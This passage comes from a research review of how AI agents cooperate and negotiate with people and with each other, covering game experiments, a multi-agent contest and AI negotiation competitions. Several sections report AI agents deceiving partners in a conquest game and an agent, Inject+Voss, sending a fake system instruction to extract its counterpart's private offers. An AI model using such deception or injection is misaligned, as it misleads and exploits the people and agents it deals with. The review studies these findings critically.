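| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One chat before the match raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. People adapted their opening moves to the model, whose own opening moves hardly changed. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 89 per cent of first rounds at every stage of every treatment, while people did so in 50 to 65 per cent of first rounds without chat and 85 to 93 per cent when they could chat before every round.

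Anwar and Georgalos think one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 was so predictable. They took their design from a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which people played only with people. In that experiment, one conversation raised cooperation from 26 to 79 per cent, and talking before every round raised it to 90. The game also changed one move in ten at random, so these levels aren't comparable with those in the table. People who defect on each other can use later conversations to restore cooperation, but GPT-5.2 seldom gave its partners reason to do so.

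When cooperation did break down, the person was usually responsible:

| Chat with GPT-5.2 | Matches in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the person defected first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 99.6% |
| Once | 27% | 82% |
| Before every round | 32% | 95% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three matches to 52 per cent in the last three, which suggests that some people learned from this. The researchers did not ask people what they expected, so the early defections could reflect distrust or an attempt to exploit a cooperative machine.

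Earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be an AI. In this experiment, people who could chat with their partner cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5 per cent of the time, and the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. The safest conclusion is that people who can chat with the AI cooperate with it about as much as with another person.

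No group of people played each other without chat, so the experiment can't show whether chat removed a penalty or whether there was none to begin with. The two AI treatments with chat also took place in Lancaster, and the other two treatments in Birmingham. Both groups of students followed the same procedure, and the change of laboratory is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, though it could explain a larger share of a gap of 8. People also had 120 seconds for each chat with the AI but 40 with another person, to allow for the model's slower replies.

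### What people's strategies were

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people followed. They assumed that each person used one of six strategies but occasionally slipped. They then found the mix of strategies and the rate of slips that would make the observed choices most likely.

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the match. The last row of the table combines two strategies. One punishes for two rounds, and the other repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

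| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other two | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

When players could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, but its estimated share against the AI was zero. The most common single strategy against the AI was unconditional cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with humans and cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2.

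The difficulty with this conclusion is that most of these strategies look identical while both players cooperate:

| Strategy | No defection so far | Partner defected last round | Partner defected earlier but has since cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

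Researchers can distinguish people who always cooperate from people who retaliate only in rounds that follow a defection. These made up 47 per cent of rounds with a silent AI, 29 per cent with another person and 16 per cent with an AI that people could talk to. Each person played 30 rounds, so the researchers had about five informative rounds per person in each of the chat treatments with GPT-5.2. A person who always cooperated in those treatments might have retaliated against a partner who defected more often.

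The statistical evidence for the absence of tit-for-tat is fairly clear. The evidence for the rise in unconditional cooperation, from 15 to 40 per cent, is weaker, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from slightly below zero to 52 percentage points. The "other two" strategies account for 42 per cent of play in that treatment, and both respond to what the partner does.

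Even if the change in strategy is real, people's attitude to machines may not be the cause. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences between treatments to the human players because GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. This is a good argument when both groups played with GPT-5.2, but when one group played with other people, the partners' behavior differed too. People whose partners sometimes defect have a reason to learn tit-for-tat that people playing with GPT-5.2 usually lack.

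### Whose threats were empty

When two people could chat before every round, half of their contributions were no longer than two words and only 3 per cent stated a rule for future rounds. People discussed payoffs more than twice as often with GPT-5.2 than with each other, and asked more questions about strategy. The researchers suspect that people were responding to the model's style, since it wrote long messages about strategy. The longer chat time may also have contributed.

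Anwar and Georgalos report that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. However, these figures combine messages from both sides, and GPT-5.2 wrote almost all the relevant ones. In the treatment with chat before every round, it made about 544 of the 558 threats. The researchers could check 108 threats that followed a partner's defection, and at least 94 of those must have come from the model.

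The result therefore mostly describes GPT-5.2, which often threatened punishment and then cooperated. Some of these threats may not have been bluffs. If a person had just defected and the model threatened to retaliate next time but cooperated in the current round, the measure would count that threat as empty.

GPT-5.2 did adjust to the conversation in at least one way, since its average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds with chat before every round. This leniency may have helped restore cooperation, but a person who noticed it could also defect occasionally and face little punishment.

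### A conquest game with private deals

In the prisoner's dilemma, the one obvious deal is for both players to cooperate. In a game with several players, people also have to decide whom to approach, what to ask for and when to abandon an ally. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game built around these choices. The game is meant to be simpler than Diplomacy, where skill at planning moves can matter more than skill at working with others.

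Four players fight over 12 territories in a game based on the board game Risk. Ten territories form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control movement across the board. Each player has a secret objective to capture two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border, so they can also trade information.

On each turn, a player first places two new troops, plus two for each region they control. They can then attack neighbours, with dice deciding the result, and open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, though any agreements are non-binding. A player can also place up to two support troops on an opponent's territory. Players can't use these troops themselves, so giving them away has no immediate downside, but it strengthens someone who may later attack.

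In one game, the player with the yellow pieces hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and allied with both Blue and Green. Yellow then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, used Blue's support to recover, and then turned on Blue to win.

### One person against three models

Forty students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers drew the opponents from six models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and did not tell the players which ones they faced. They then replayed the same starting positions with a model in place of the person. One set of replays used a random mix of the six models and another used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

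People won 41.5 per cent of their games. The mix of models won 22 per cent from the same positions and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, so people were about as good as the strongest model in the study and much better than the average one. They got there by negotiating differently:

| | People | Mix of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
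| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements carried out | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents approached for talks | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

O'Neill and colleagues report that people closed 73.5 per cent of deals in two places of their paper and 83.5 per cent in another, but on either figure people failed to reach a deal far more often than the models did. The largest difference was in promises of support. People received almost six for each one they gave, while the models gave more than they received.

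The models may have been generous because developers train them to be helpful assistants. O'Neill and colleagues note that this training conflicts with the demands of a competitive game. People took advantage of the models' generosity in this game, which only one player can win, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, talk led people to cooperate with a cooperative model.

The evidence on reliability is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the gap between 65.4 and 70.2 per cent could easily be due to chance. Only the gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from the transcripts, and a program compared them with players' later moves, so any misread agreements would affect these rates.

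Keeping agreements is different from being honest, because an agent can keep every specific promise while hiding that it plans to attack. The researchers had GPT-5.2 read the models' private explanations of their messages and judge whether each model had tried to mislead its partner. GPT-5.2 found deception in 20 per cent of negotiations for the mix of models and 31 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also carried out the most agreements. The study has no comparable figure for people because they gave no private explanations.

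The study included no games among people, so it can't show whether people bargain this hard with everyone or only with machines. They may treat machines differently, since in Diplomacy people lied to Cicero more than to each other. It is also unclear how much the models adapted. Their prompts included earlier conversations and moves, so a model could have become more careful with someone who had broken a promise, but the results are averages over whole games and don't show whether this happened.

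### Changing how a model negotiates

The researchers then gave one model in each game a new restriction or a sentence of advice and left the three opposing models unchanged. They did this from 162 starting positions. The *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Change | Win rate | *p* value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
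| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Always return to one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Propose more favourable deals | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek more support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

A model that couldn't negotiate won little more than half as often as one that could. Its opponents could still make deals with each other, so this result measures the disadvantage of being the only player that can't negotiate. Games without any negotiation would show more about its overall value.

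O'Neill and colleagues also take the single-partner result as evidence that players need to be free to change alliances. But the win rate may have fallen by chance, and the model had instructions to keep returning to its partner "regardless of circumstances", which would handicap a player whose partner turned against it. The restriction did make the model more dependable, raising the share of agreements it carried out from 71 to 77 per cent.

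The last three changes raised the win rate by about 9 to 11 points. None of the three has a *p* value below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for testing five changes, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Still, a sentence or two of advice could greatly change how a model negotiated. The model told to deceive did so in 83 per cent of negotiations, up from 21 per cent, and carried out fewer of its agreements. The model told to ask for more also became less reliable.

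These changes made the models better at winning but worse partners for anyone who trusts what they say. The researchers tested the models only against other language models, which accept nearly every deal and offer support freely. People bargained harder in the same game, so a model that follows this advice may be less able to exploit them.

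## Unfamiliar partners and situations: the Concordia contest and related tests

A language model that bargains well against agreeable language models may do worse with people, and an agent that has mastered one game may fail at another. To check for this, researchers hold back some partners and situations while they develop an agent. They then score the finished agent with those partners and in those situations, without further training.

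### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large set of such tests for games with two to sixteen players. Agents could practise without limit in each of 21 simulated worlds, such as an orchard where apples stop growing back if players pick too many. The researchers separately trained other agents to have particular habits and reserved them for the tests. In a game about cleaning a shared river, for example, one of these unfamiliar agents cleans only if others do. Adding a new group of unfamiliar agents to an existing game creates a new test with much less work than designing a new game. The researchers created about 85 tests from the 21 worlds this way.

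A company that makes self-driving cars can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in both positions. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the unfamiliar agents they play with. In visitor mode, they are the minority, so they often have to notice the others' conventions and fit in. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) compares this mixing of populations to immigration, hence the name. It assumes that agents already know the game, so it tests them on new partners but not on new rules.

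Many agents did well with their training partners and badly with strangers. In a game much like the A/B game, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as selfish agents, but in the test they scored closer to an agent that moved at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so players who didn't cooperate could exploit them. The test counted only the tested agents' own points, but the strangers generally earned more when they played with agents trained for the group's reward. An agent could therefore score badly and still benefit its partners.

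### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models in a contest in autumn 2024, which they described in a December 2025 paper. Each agent plays a character with a name, memories and a personality. The agent reads a description of what the character sees and writes what the character tries to do. A game master, also built on a language model, decides what happens, tells the players and calculates their scores.

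All contestants had to use Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. They wrote the code around it, which determined the model's prompts, the information to store and the calculations to run. They could practise on public scenarios from five families, but the final scenarios were hidden.

| Family | What the players do | Skills the designers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then choose moves in short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
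| Pub | Agree on where to meet, though friends prefer different pubs and one may be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

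The designers gave the background characters set habits, such as being naively generous, being stubborn or cooperating only if others do. As in Melting Pot, the tested agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes a visitor in the minority.

Smith and colleagues call a scenario "cooperation-eliciting" if an agent does well when, and only when, it takes the available opportunities for mutual gain. This depends on the characters as well as the rules. Suppose four workers each earn 1 coin a day for five days. A strike on the first day costs the strikers that day's pay, but if at least three people join, everyone earns 2 coins on each of the remaining days. The agent's best choice depends on the other three workers:

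| The other three workers | Agent strikes | Agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Two will strike only if the agent does, and one never will | 8 | 5 |
| None will strike | 4 | 5 |
| All will strike whatever the agent does | 8 | 9 |

Only the first group makes this scenario cooperation-eliciting. Striking achieves nothing with the second group, and the agent can benefit from the third group's strike without joining it. The designers tried to choose characters whose cooperation was possible and worth earning. They also included some uncooperative groups in the final test to see whether agents could recognise them.

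### Bargaining over bruised apples

In a haggling scenario, the game master tells the agent who it is and what the other merchant has just said. The contestant's code combines this with the character's memories and prompts Gemma for a reply. The other merchant responds, and the exchange continues for several rounds.

In one exchange, an agent played Maeve Parsnipvale, who was selling apples to Linnea. Maeve admitted the apples were bruised but suggested they would make a delicious pie. She said she had paid two coins for each apple and would accept one and a half. Linnea offered one coin, which seemed too low, but Maeve came down to one and a quarter, and they eventually made a deal.

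A language model that summarised the exchange praised Maeve's patience and cooperative intent. But if she really had paid two coins for each apple, both of her prices were below cost. Selling at a loss may be better than keeping bruised apples, or it may be a mistake, and we can't tell which from a friendly tone.

The contest scored agents on their own results, on the assumption that they would need to cooperate to do well. The researchers rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1:

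score = (result − worst possible result) / (best possible result − worst possible result).

Suppose an apple is worth 1 coin to the seller and 2 to the buyer, and the worst possible result is no deal. A price of 1.50 splits the gain equally and gives the seller a score of 0.5. A seller who insists on 1.90 scores 0.9 if the buyer accepts and 0 otherwise. A naively generous buyer might accept, so this kind of score can reward taking advantage of someone. One team described the contest as zero-sum and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning.

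### Scores and changing ranks

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents' average score was 0.426. A fair deal can score well below the maximum, so this average doesn't mean that the agents missed more than half of their opportunities to cooperate. Comparison with the "rational agent" baseline is more informative. Only five agents did clearly better than this baseline, and most of the others did about the same or worse.

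The five agents with the highest Elo ratings on the hidden scenarios then played in a final with each other and the baseline. The researchers ranked the finalists by Elo and by three voting methods, which treat the results as votes for one agent over another. All three voting methods gave the same order.

| Agent | Elo on hidden scenarios | Elo in the final | Place in the final by voting methods |
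|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) | 4th |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 2nd |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 5th |
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1st |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 3rd |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 6th |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, fell from first place to last by Elo. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground among the other players while considering its own expected profit. Each approach had only one agent in the final, so this is weak evidence that looking for common ground generalises better. MegaMind's original lead over cgcal was also only 24 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that it would be expected to do better about 53 per cent of the time.

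Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Teams could submit an agent every day and see its score, so they may have tuned their agents to the public scenarios. The hidden scenarios changed the time, place and number of players, but they came from the same five families and so were still fairly similar to the public ones.

### Where the agents failed

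The designers had marked in advance which scenarios required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising when someone isn't cooperating and responding with a suitable punishment, as S# did with its trigger strategies. The weakest agents were particularly bad at this, while the best differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

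With only five families, it is hard to separate these skills from everything else that makes a game difficult. For example, following conventions appears only in the reality show, so agents may have struggled there for another reason. Persuasion appears in every family except haggling, so its apparent effect may be partly due to haggling being easier.

Agents also failed in more basic ways. They got distracted, lost track of their goals or made selfish choices, and contestants often found that an agent said one thing and did another. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these problems to Gemma itself. Much stronger models are now available, so the scores show what a small model could do in 2024 and shouldn't be read as a limit on language models.

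The contest's main limitation is that no people took part. Language models played the background characters, which the designers based on their own idea of common human habits. These characters may be easier to deal with than people. In the conquest game in the previous section, language models agreed to deals much more readily than people did. There are also no human scores on the same scenarios, so it's unclear whether 0.426 is poor by human standards.

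### One training partner and many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested their agents with people. Most earlier agents for the cooking game Overcooked trained with many partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead used self-play, with each agent partnered only with itself, but kept changing the kitchen.

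A simpler game on a small grid illustrates the idea. Two agents start on opposite sides, with one green square above them and one below, and earn points while they stand on different green squares. As in the A/B game, separate runs of self-play can settle on different conventions, here "red goes up" or "red goes down", so agents from different runs may head for the same square. Training with varied partners can teach an agent to go wherever its partner doesn't, but it may learn this only for those two squares.

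If the squares and starting positions change every game, "go up" is no longer a useful rule. The agent has to find the green squares and work out which one its partner is heading for, and both skills also help with a new partner. Changing the layout also exposes the agent to many more situations, so a new partner is less likely to lead it into one it can't handle.

A perfect partner needs three steps to reach its square, losing 1 point each time, and then gains 2 points on each of the other 97 steps. It therefore scores

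(−3 + 97 × 2) / 200 = 0.955,

where 200 is the score for standing on the right square throughout. The agents trained on varied layouts averaged 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, in a layout they had never seen.

Varied layouts don't remove every source of confusion. When the researchers added two pink squares, so that a pair could succeed on either colour, the agents also had to agree on a colour, and moving the squares around doesn't favour either one. The average score in the original layout fell to 0.404, still better than 0.251 for agents trained with varied partners and 0.083 for ordinary self-play.

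For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They compared agents trained on these kitchens with two kinds of agent trained in a single kitchen. One kind used the 2021 method, which trains an agent with a varied collection of partners. The other, E3T, learned to predict its partner's actions while playing with a partly random copy of itself. Both single-kitchen kinds scored zero in 100 new kitchens. They had apparently learned sequences of movements for one kitchen rather than how to make and deliver soup wherever the ingredients were.

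This result is striking, but the new kitchens were partly familiar to the agents trained on varied layouts. The program took the walls from five standard kitchens and changed the positions of the pots, ingredients and other items. The test therefore shows that the agents could cope with rearranged kitchens, but not whether they could cope with very different ones.

### Eighty people in two kitchens

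The researchers recruited 80 people online, 40 for each of two difficult kitchens. Participants played with the agents in random order and rated each one. The agents trained on varied layouts had never encountered these kitchens, while the main agents they were compared with had trained in them.

People scored higher with the new agents than with agents trained by the 2021 method, but lower than with E3T. They still rated the new agents as the best at adapting to them, the most consistent, the most enjoyable to work with and the least frustrating. The version with the clearest ratings advantage over E3T had received some extra training in the test kitchen, which made it worse in other kitchens.

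The new agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues think getting out of the way is a general habit that helps in many kitchens, even if it sometimes lowers the score. An agent that adapts to a person with a poor strategy may also score less than one that sticks to its own plan. As in the target-chasing game, people did not score highest with the partner they liked best.

The study doesn't show that varied tasks are always better than varied partners. Agents trained with both varied kitchens and E3T's partly random partner averaged 28 points with one another in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained with varied kitchens alone. The researchers suspect that the combination needs larger networks and more training. Overcooked is also a common-payoff game, so the agents never learned to deal with someone who gains by exploiting them. In Melting Pot,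 agents that had met only cooperators failed for this reason, and new kitchens alone would not have prepared them for exploitation.

### A company's test of current models

In November, Skillprint (2026), a company that studies people through games, announced results from a platform game in which a virtual rope ties teammates together. Like Hanabi, it is a common-payoff game. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that human-only teams won 84 per cent of their games and AI-only teams won 14 per cent.

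These figures cover the 25 human-only and 800 AI-only games. The announcement gives no win rate for the 128 games in which people and AI played together, although those games would show how well the models work with people. It also reports that teams of two people and one AI did better when a person led, and that people fell more often with AI teammates than in human-only teams.

The gap between 84 and 14 per cent is too large to be chance, even though 84 per cent of 25 games is only 21 wins, but its cause is unclear. In a game that depends on timing, a model may fail because it reacts slowly or misreads the screen rather than because it cooperates badly. Having each model play alone would help separate these explanations. The teams being compared also need to be the same size, because the AI teams won less often as they grew from two players to four.

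Skillprint refers readers to a longer account of the experiment. To rely on the results, readers would need that account to include the win rates for mixed teams, how many different people took part, how the researchers decided who led, and how much practice everyone had. Practice may matter a great deal. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis suggesting that earlier research was too pessimistic about such teams.

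An independent repeat would also be valuable because Skillprint has a commercial interest. In August 2026, it launched a service that turns gameplay into data on human behaviour for AI developers, and a finding that models are poor teammates could help sell that service.

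## Beyond the game: advice, negotiation and transfer from training on games

The agents that handled rearranged kitchens and unfamiliar merchants were still playing the kind of game they had trained on. Developers who train agents on games often hope the skills will carry over to tasks outside games, such as helping colleagues settle a disagreement at work.

### Four conditions for transfer

Suppose researchers train a language model on thousands of rounds of the A/B game and then ask it to help two colleagues divide the holiday shifts. The experiment has to meet four conditions to show that cooperative skill has carried over.

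The model that helps with the shifts must be the same one that played the game. If engineers rewrite its instructions or add a new planner in between, those changes may explain its success. The task must also lie outside the game, and the partners must be people. Finally, the researchers need to give the same task to an agent that lacked the game training, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about compromise. If the trained model finds a schedule that both colleagues accept in 70 per cent of cases and the untrained one does so in 68 per cent, the game training probably added little.

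An even better comparison is a model given the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic puzzles. Any extra training might make a model follow instructions more closely, which would help with the schedule even if the model had learned nothing about people.

### Cicero as an adviser

Cicero was better at choosing moves than at persuading people, so a person and Cicero might do better together than either would alone. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. Pholus watches a game of Diplomacy from one player's point of view, runs Cicero as if it were playing that country, and shows the player the resulting orders and messages as suggestions. It works out new advice whenever the player sends a message.

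Pholus considers the player's plans more when advising on messages than when advising on moves. To advise on messages, it uses the orders the player has entered to infer the intent that guides Cicero's writing, then suggests whom to write to and what to say. To advise on moves, it looks for the orders that Cicero values most, given the board and the conversations so far. A player cannot tell Pholus, for example, that they want to stay allied with Germany and concentrate on defeating Austria.

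In one game, a player controlling Austria planned to take Serbia and Greece, assuming that Italy and Russia would cooperate. Pholus suggested a more defensive opening. The player combined the two ideas, allying with Italy against Turkey while using the army in Vienna to guard against a Russian attack.

Gu and colleagues ran 12 games of Diplomacy with 41 people, two to five per game. The novices had never played before and didn't know the rules, while the veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. Copies of Cicero also played, and won eight of the games. Every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive advice about messages, moves, both or neither.

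| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates probably understate how much the advice influenced players. Pholus produced new suggestions after every message, but a player can submit only one set of orders per turn. Players also reworded suggestions before sending them. For example, when Pholus proposed "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning both players should move there and block each other, the player sent the same question as a full sentence.

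At the start of a turn, 80 per cent of novices' orders on average matched the advice from Pholus, and by the end this had fallen by about ten percentage points. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that novices didn't follow Pholus blindly. But people who have only just learned the rules seem unlikely to think of so many of the same orders unaided. Some may have started from the advice and then changed it after talking to other players.

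The researchers used a regression to estimate how each kind of advice was related to the number of supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn, controlling for the player's country and experience and for how far the game had progressed. Players did best with both kinds of advice, and move advice alone was slightly helpful. Turns without advice had a coefficient of about −0.05, which would add up to roughly −0.7 centres over 14 turns.

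Message advice alone was associated with worse results, possibly because Pholus wrote the messages to support the player's own orders, so a novice with a bad plan got help promoting it. The estimate could also be due to chance, since 1,070 player turns is a fairly small sample once divided among four settings and two levels of experience.

In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, although three or four usually are. In the other four of those games, the novices finished with more centres than they had at the start. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice can bring novices up to the level of veterans. However, the advice changed from turn to turn, so no group of novices played whole games without it. Advice could also affect the turns without it, because an alliance that a player makes with Pholus's help may benefit them several turns later.

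Pholus also had an advantage that a human adviser would lack, because some of the opponents were copies of Cicero, which Cicero can presumably predict more easily than it can predict people.

As a player, Cicero tried to raise its own score and gave no weight to anyone else's. It could become a useful adviser without a change of objective, because the score it tried to raise was now that of the person it advised. But this helps only if the person shares that objective. Players complained that the advice often didn't fit their alliances, and Pholus sometimes recommended attacking a country that the player hoped to befriend. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice was less useful to players who would give up some of their own advantage for a mutual gain.

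In one game, a person playing Italy captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. Pholus suggested evasive replies, including "I thought you were lying". The player ignored Russia, asked Turkey for support instead and kept Warsaw.

Pholus meets two of the four conditions, because the underlying agent was the same and the people were real. Only the agent's role changed, and the game was still Diplomacy. The turns without advice are a useful control for whether advice helps, but they don't show whether Cicero's training to negotiate made it a better adviser than, say, a program that had only learned to choose moves. Testing that would require giving players advice from both.

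### Warmth and dominance in 180,098 negotiations

Bargaining over a lease is closer to everyday work than Diplomacy is. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), researchers held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. *PNAS* published the study the following year (MIT Sloan, 2026). All the negotiators used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions.

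Participants first practised on the sale of a lamp, and the organisers then tested their agents on the sale of a table. In the final round, each of the 197 agents faced every other agent in three scenarios, once in each role.

| Scenario | Negotiations | Ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a used table | 64,262 | 75% |
| Price of a used chair | 38,612 | 68% |
| Terms of an employment contract | 38,612 | 69% |
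| Terms of a rental contract | 38,612 | 63% |

The furniture sales were only about price, so once a deal was possible, one side's gain was the other's loss. In the contracts, the two sides cared about different terms and could both gain by trading one for another. For example, a tenant might accept a longer lease in return for a lower rent.

To measure warmth and dominance, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on both traits. Warm instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy, while dominant ones emphasised firmness and the agent's own interests. An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a random fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

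Warmth here describes what an agent was instructed to do, whereas McKee and colleagues measured it in the game Coins by asking people for their impressions of a partner.

Warmer agents reached more deals, gained more value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Warmer agents tended to express gratitude, use positive language and ask questions, all of which were associated with better results. Longer conversations were associated with dominance and with failure to agree, though difficulty agreeing may have made the conversations longer.

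In the furniture sales, an agent that reached no deal scored zero, which helps explain how a warm agent could come out ahead. Suppose a warm agent gains $40 from each deal and reaches one 80 per cent of the time, while a tougher agent gains $50 but reaches one only 60 per cent of the time. The warm agent averages $32 per negotiation and the tougher one $30.

MIT Sloan's full announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose instructions called for ruthless tactics. Its counterparts often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal." It did well on deals, value and its counterparts' satisfaction. Its manner was warm, but its instructions gave it no reason to seek a good outcome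 for the other side.

Participants didn't seem to draw the same lesson from the preliminary round. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, the average agent became less warm and more dominant after participants saw their results.

These findings are only associations, because warmth was not randomly assigned. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer or more thorough ones. Researchers could isolate the effect of warmth by changing only the tone of a set of instructions and running the negotiations again.

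### What AI-only bargaining says about people

AI agents conducted all the negotiations and also produced the satisfaction ratings. To check these ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues used transcripts from another study in which people had bargained with each other or with an AI and then filled in a questionnaire. An AI agent read each transcript and answered the same questions from the person's point of view. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.576, so the AI's answers accounted for about a third of the variation in people's answers.

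The researchers conclude that the patterns of satisfaction in their competition would probably appear among people too. The check partly supports the satisfaction ratings, but it doesn't show how people would have acted. A person might see through Therapist 2.0's sympathy and refuse a deal that GPT-4o-mini accepted.

Inject+Voss, one of the most successful agents at claiming value, used a trick that would hardly work on a person. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one. It assured the counterpart that Inject+Voss would not see the answer, then used the answer to bargain. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition, which hurt its overall ranking. Michelle Vaccaro, the study's lead author, said in the announcement that what works against an AI agent differs from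 what works against a human.

The overall winner, NegoMate, got its advantage by preparing before each negotiation, when it analysed its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues found that an agent of this kind earned the most points in the contract scenarios and ranked second for counterpart satisfaction. Preparation is also standard advice for human negotiators, so this result seems more likely than the trick to carry over to bargaining with people.

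*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. People and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, but the models made more conservative proposals. The statistical agents gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers.

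*LLM Rationalis?* reports a larger difference between people and models. People adjusted smoothly to the situation and inferred their opponent's position, while four language models started from extreme offers and aimed for fixed points however much bargaining power they had. This is not fully consistent with the conservative trading in the other study, perhaps because the games and models differed. If models depart from human bargaining in different ways in different settings, no simple correction can turn AI-only results into predictions about people.

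The competition is weak evidence of transfer. The agents kept their instructions in new scenarios, and contracts resemble real work, but each side still received a private list of what every term was worth, and no agent negotiated with a person. The researchers also didn't train the agents on games, so they couldn't measure the effect of such training. The study is best read as evidence about which instructions work when copies of one small model negotiate with each other only once. Vaccaro and colleagues call for studies with people and for repeated negotiations, in which a reputation for warmth or trickery could matter more.

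### Rewarding a moral rule

Researchers can also change the model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and wrote moral rules into the reward, rather than rewarding only the model's own points.

One rule comes from deontological ethics, which judges actions by whether they follow a duty. The model loses reward if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The rule does not penalize defecting against a partner who has just defected, so the model can retaliate.

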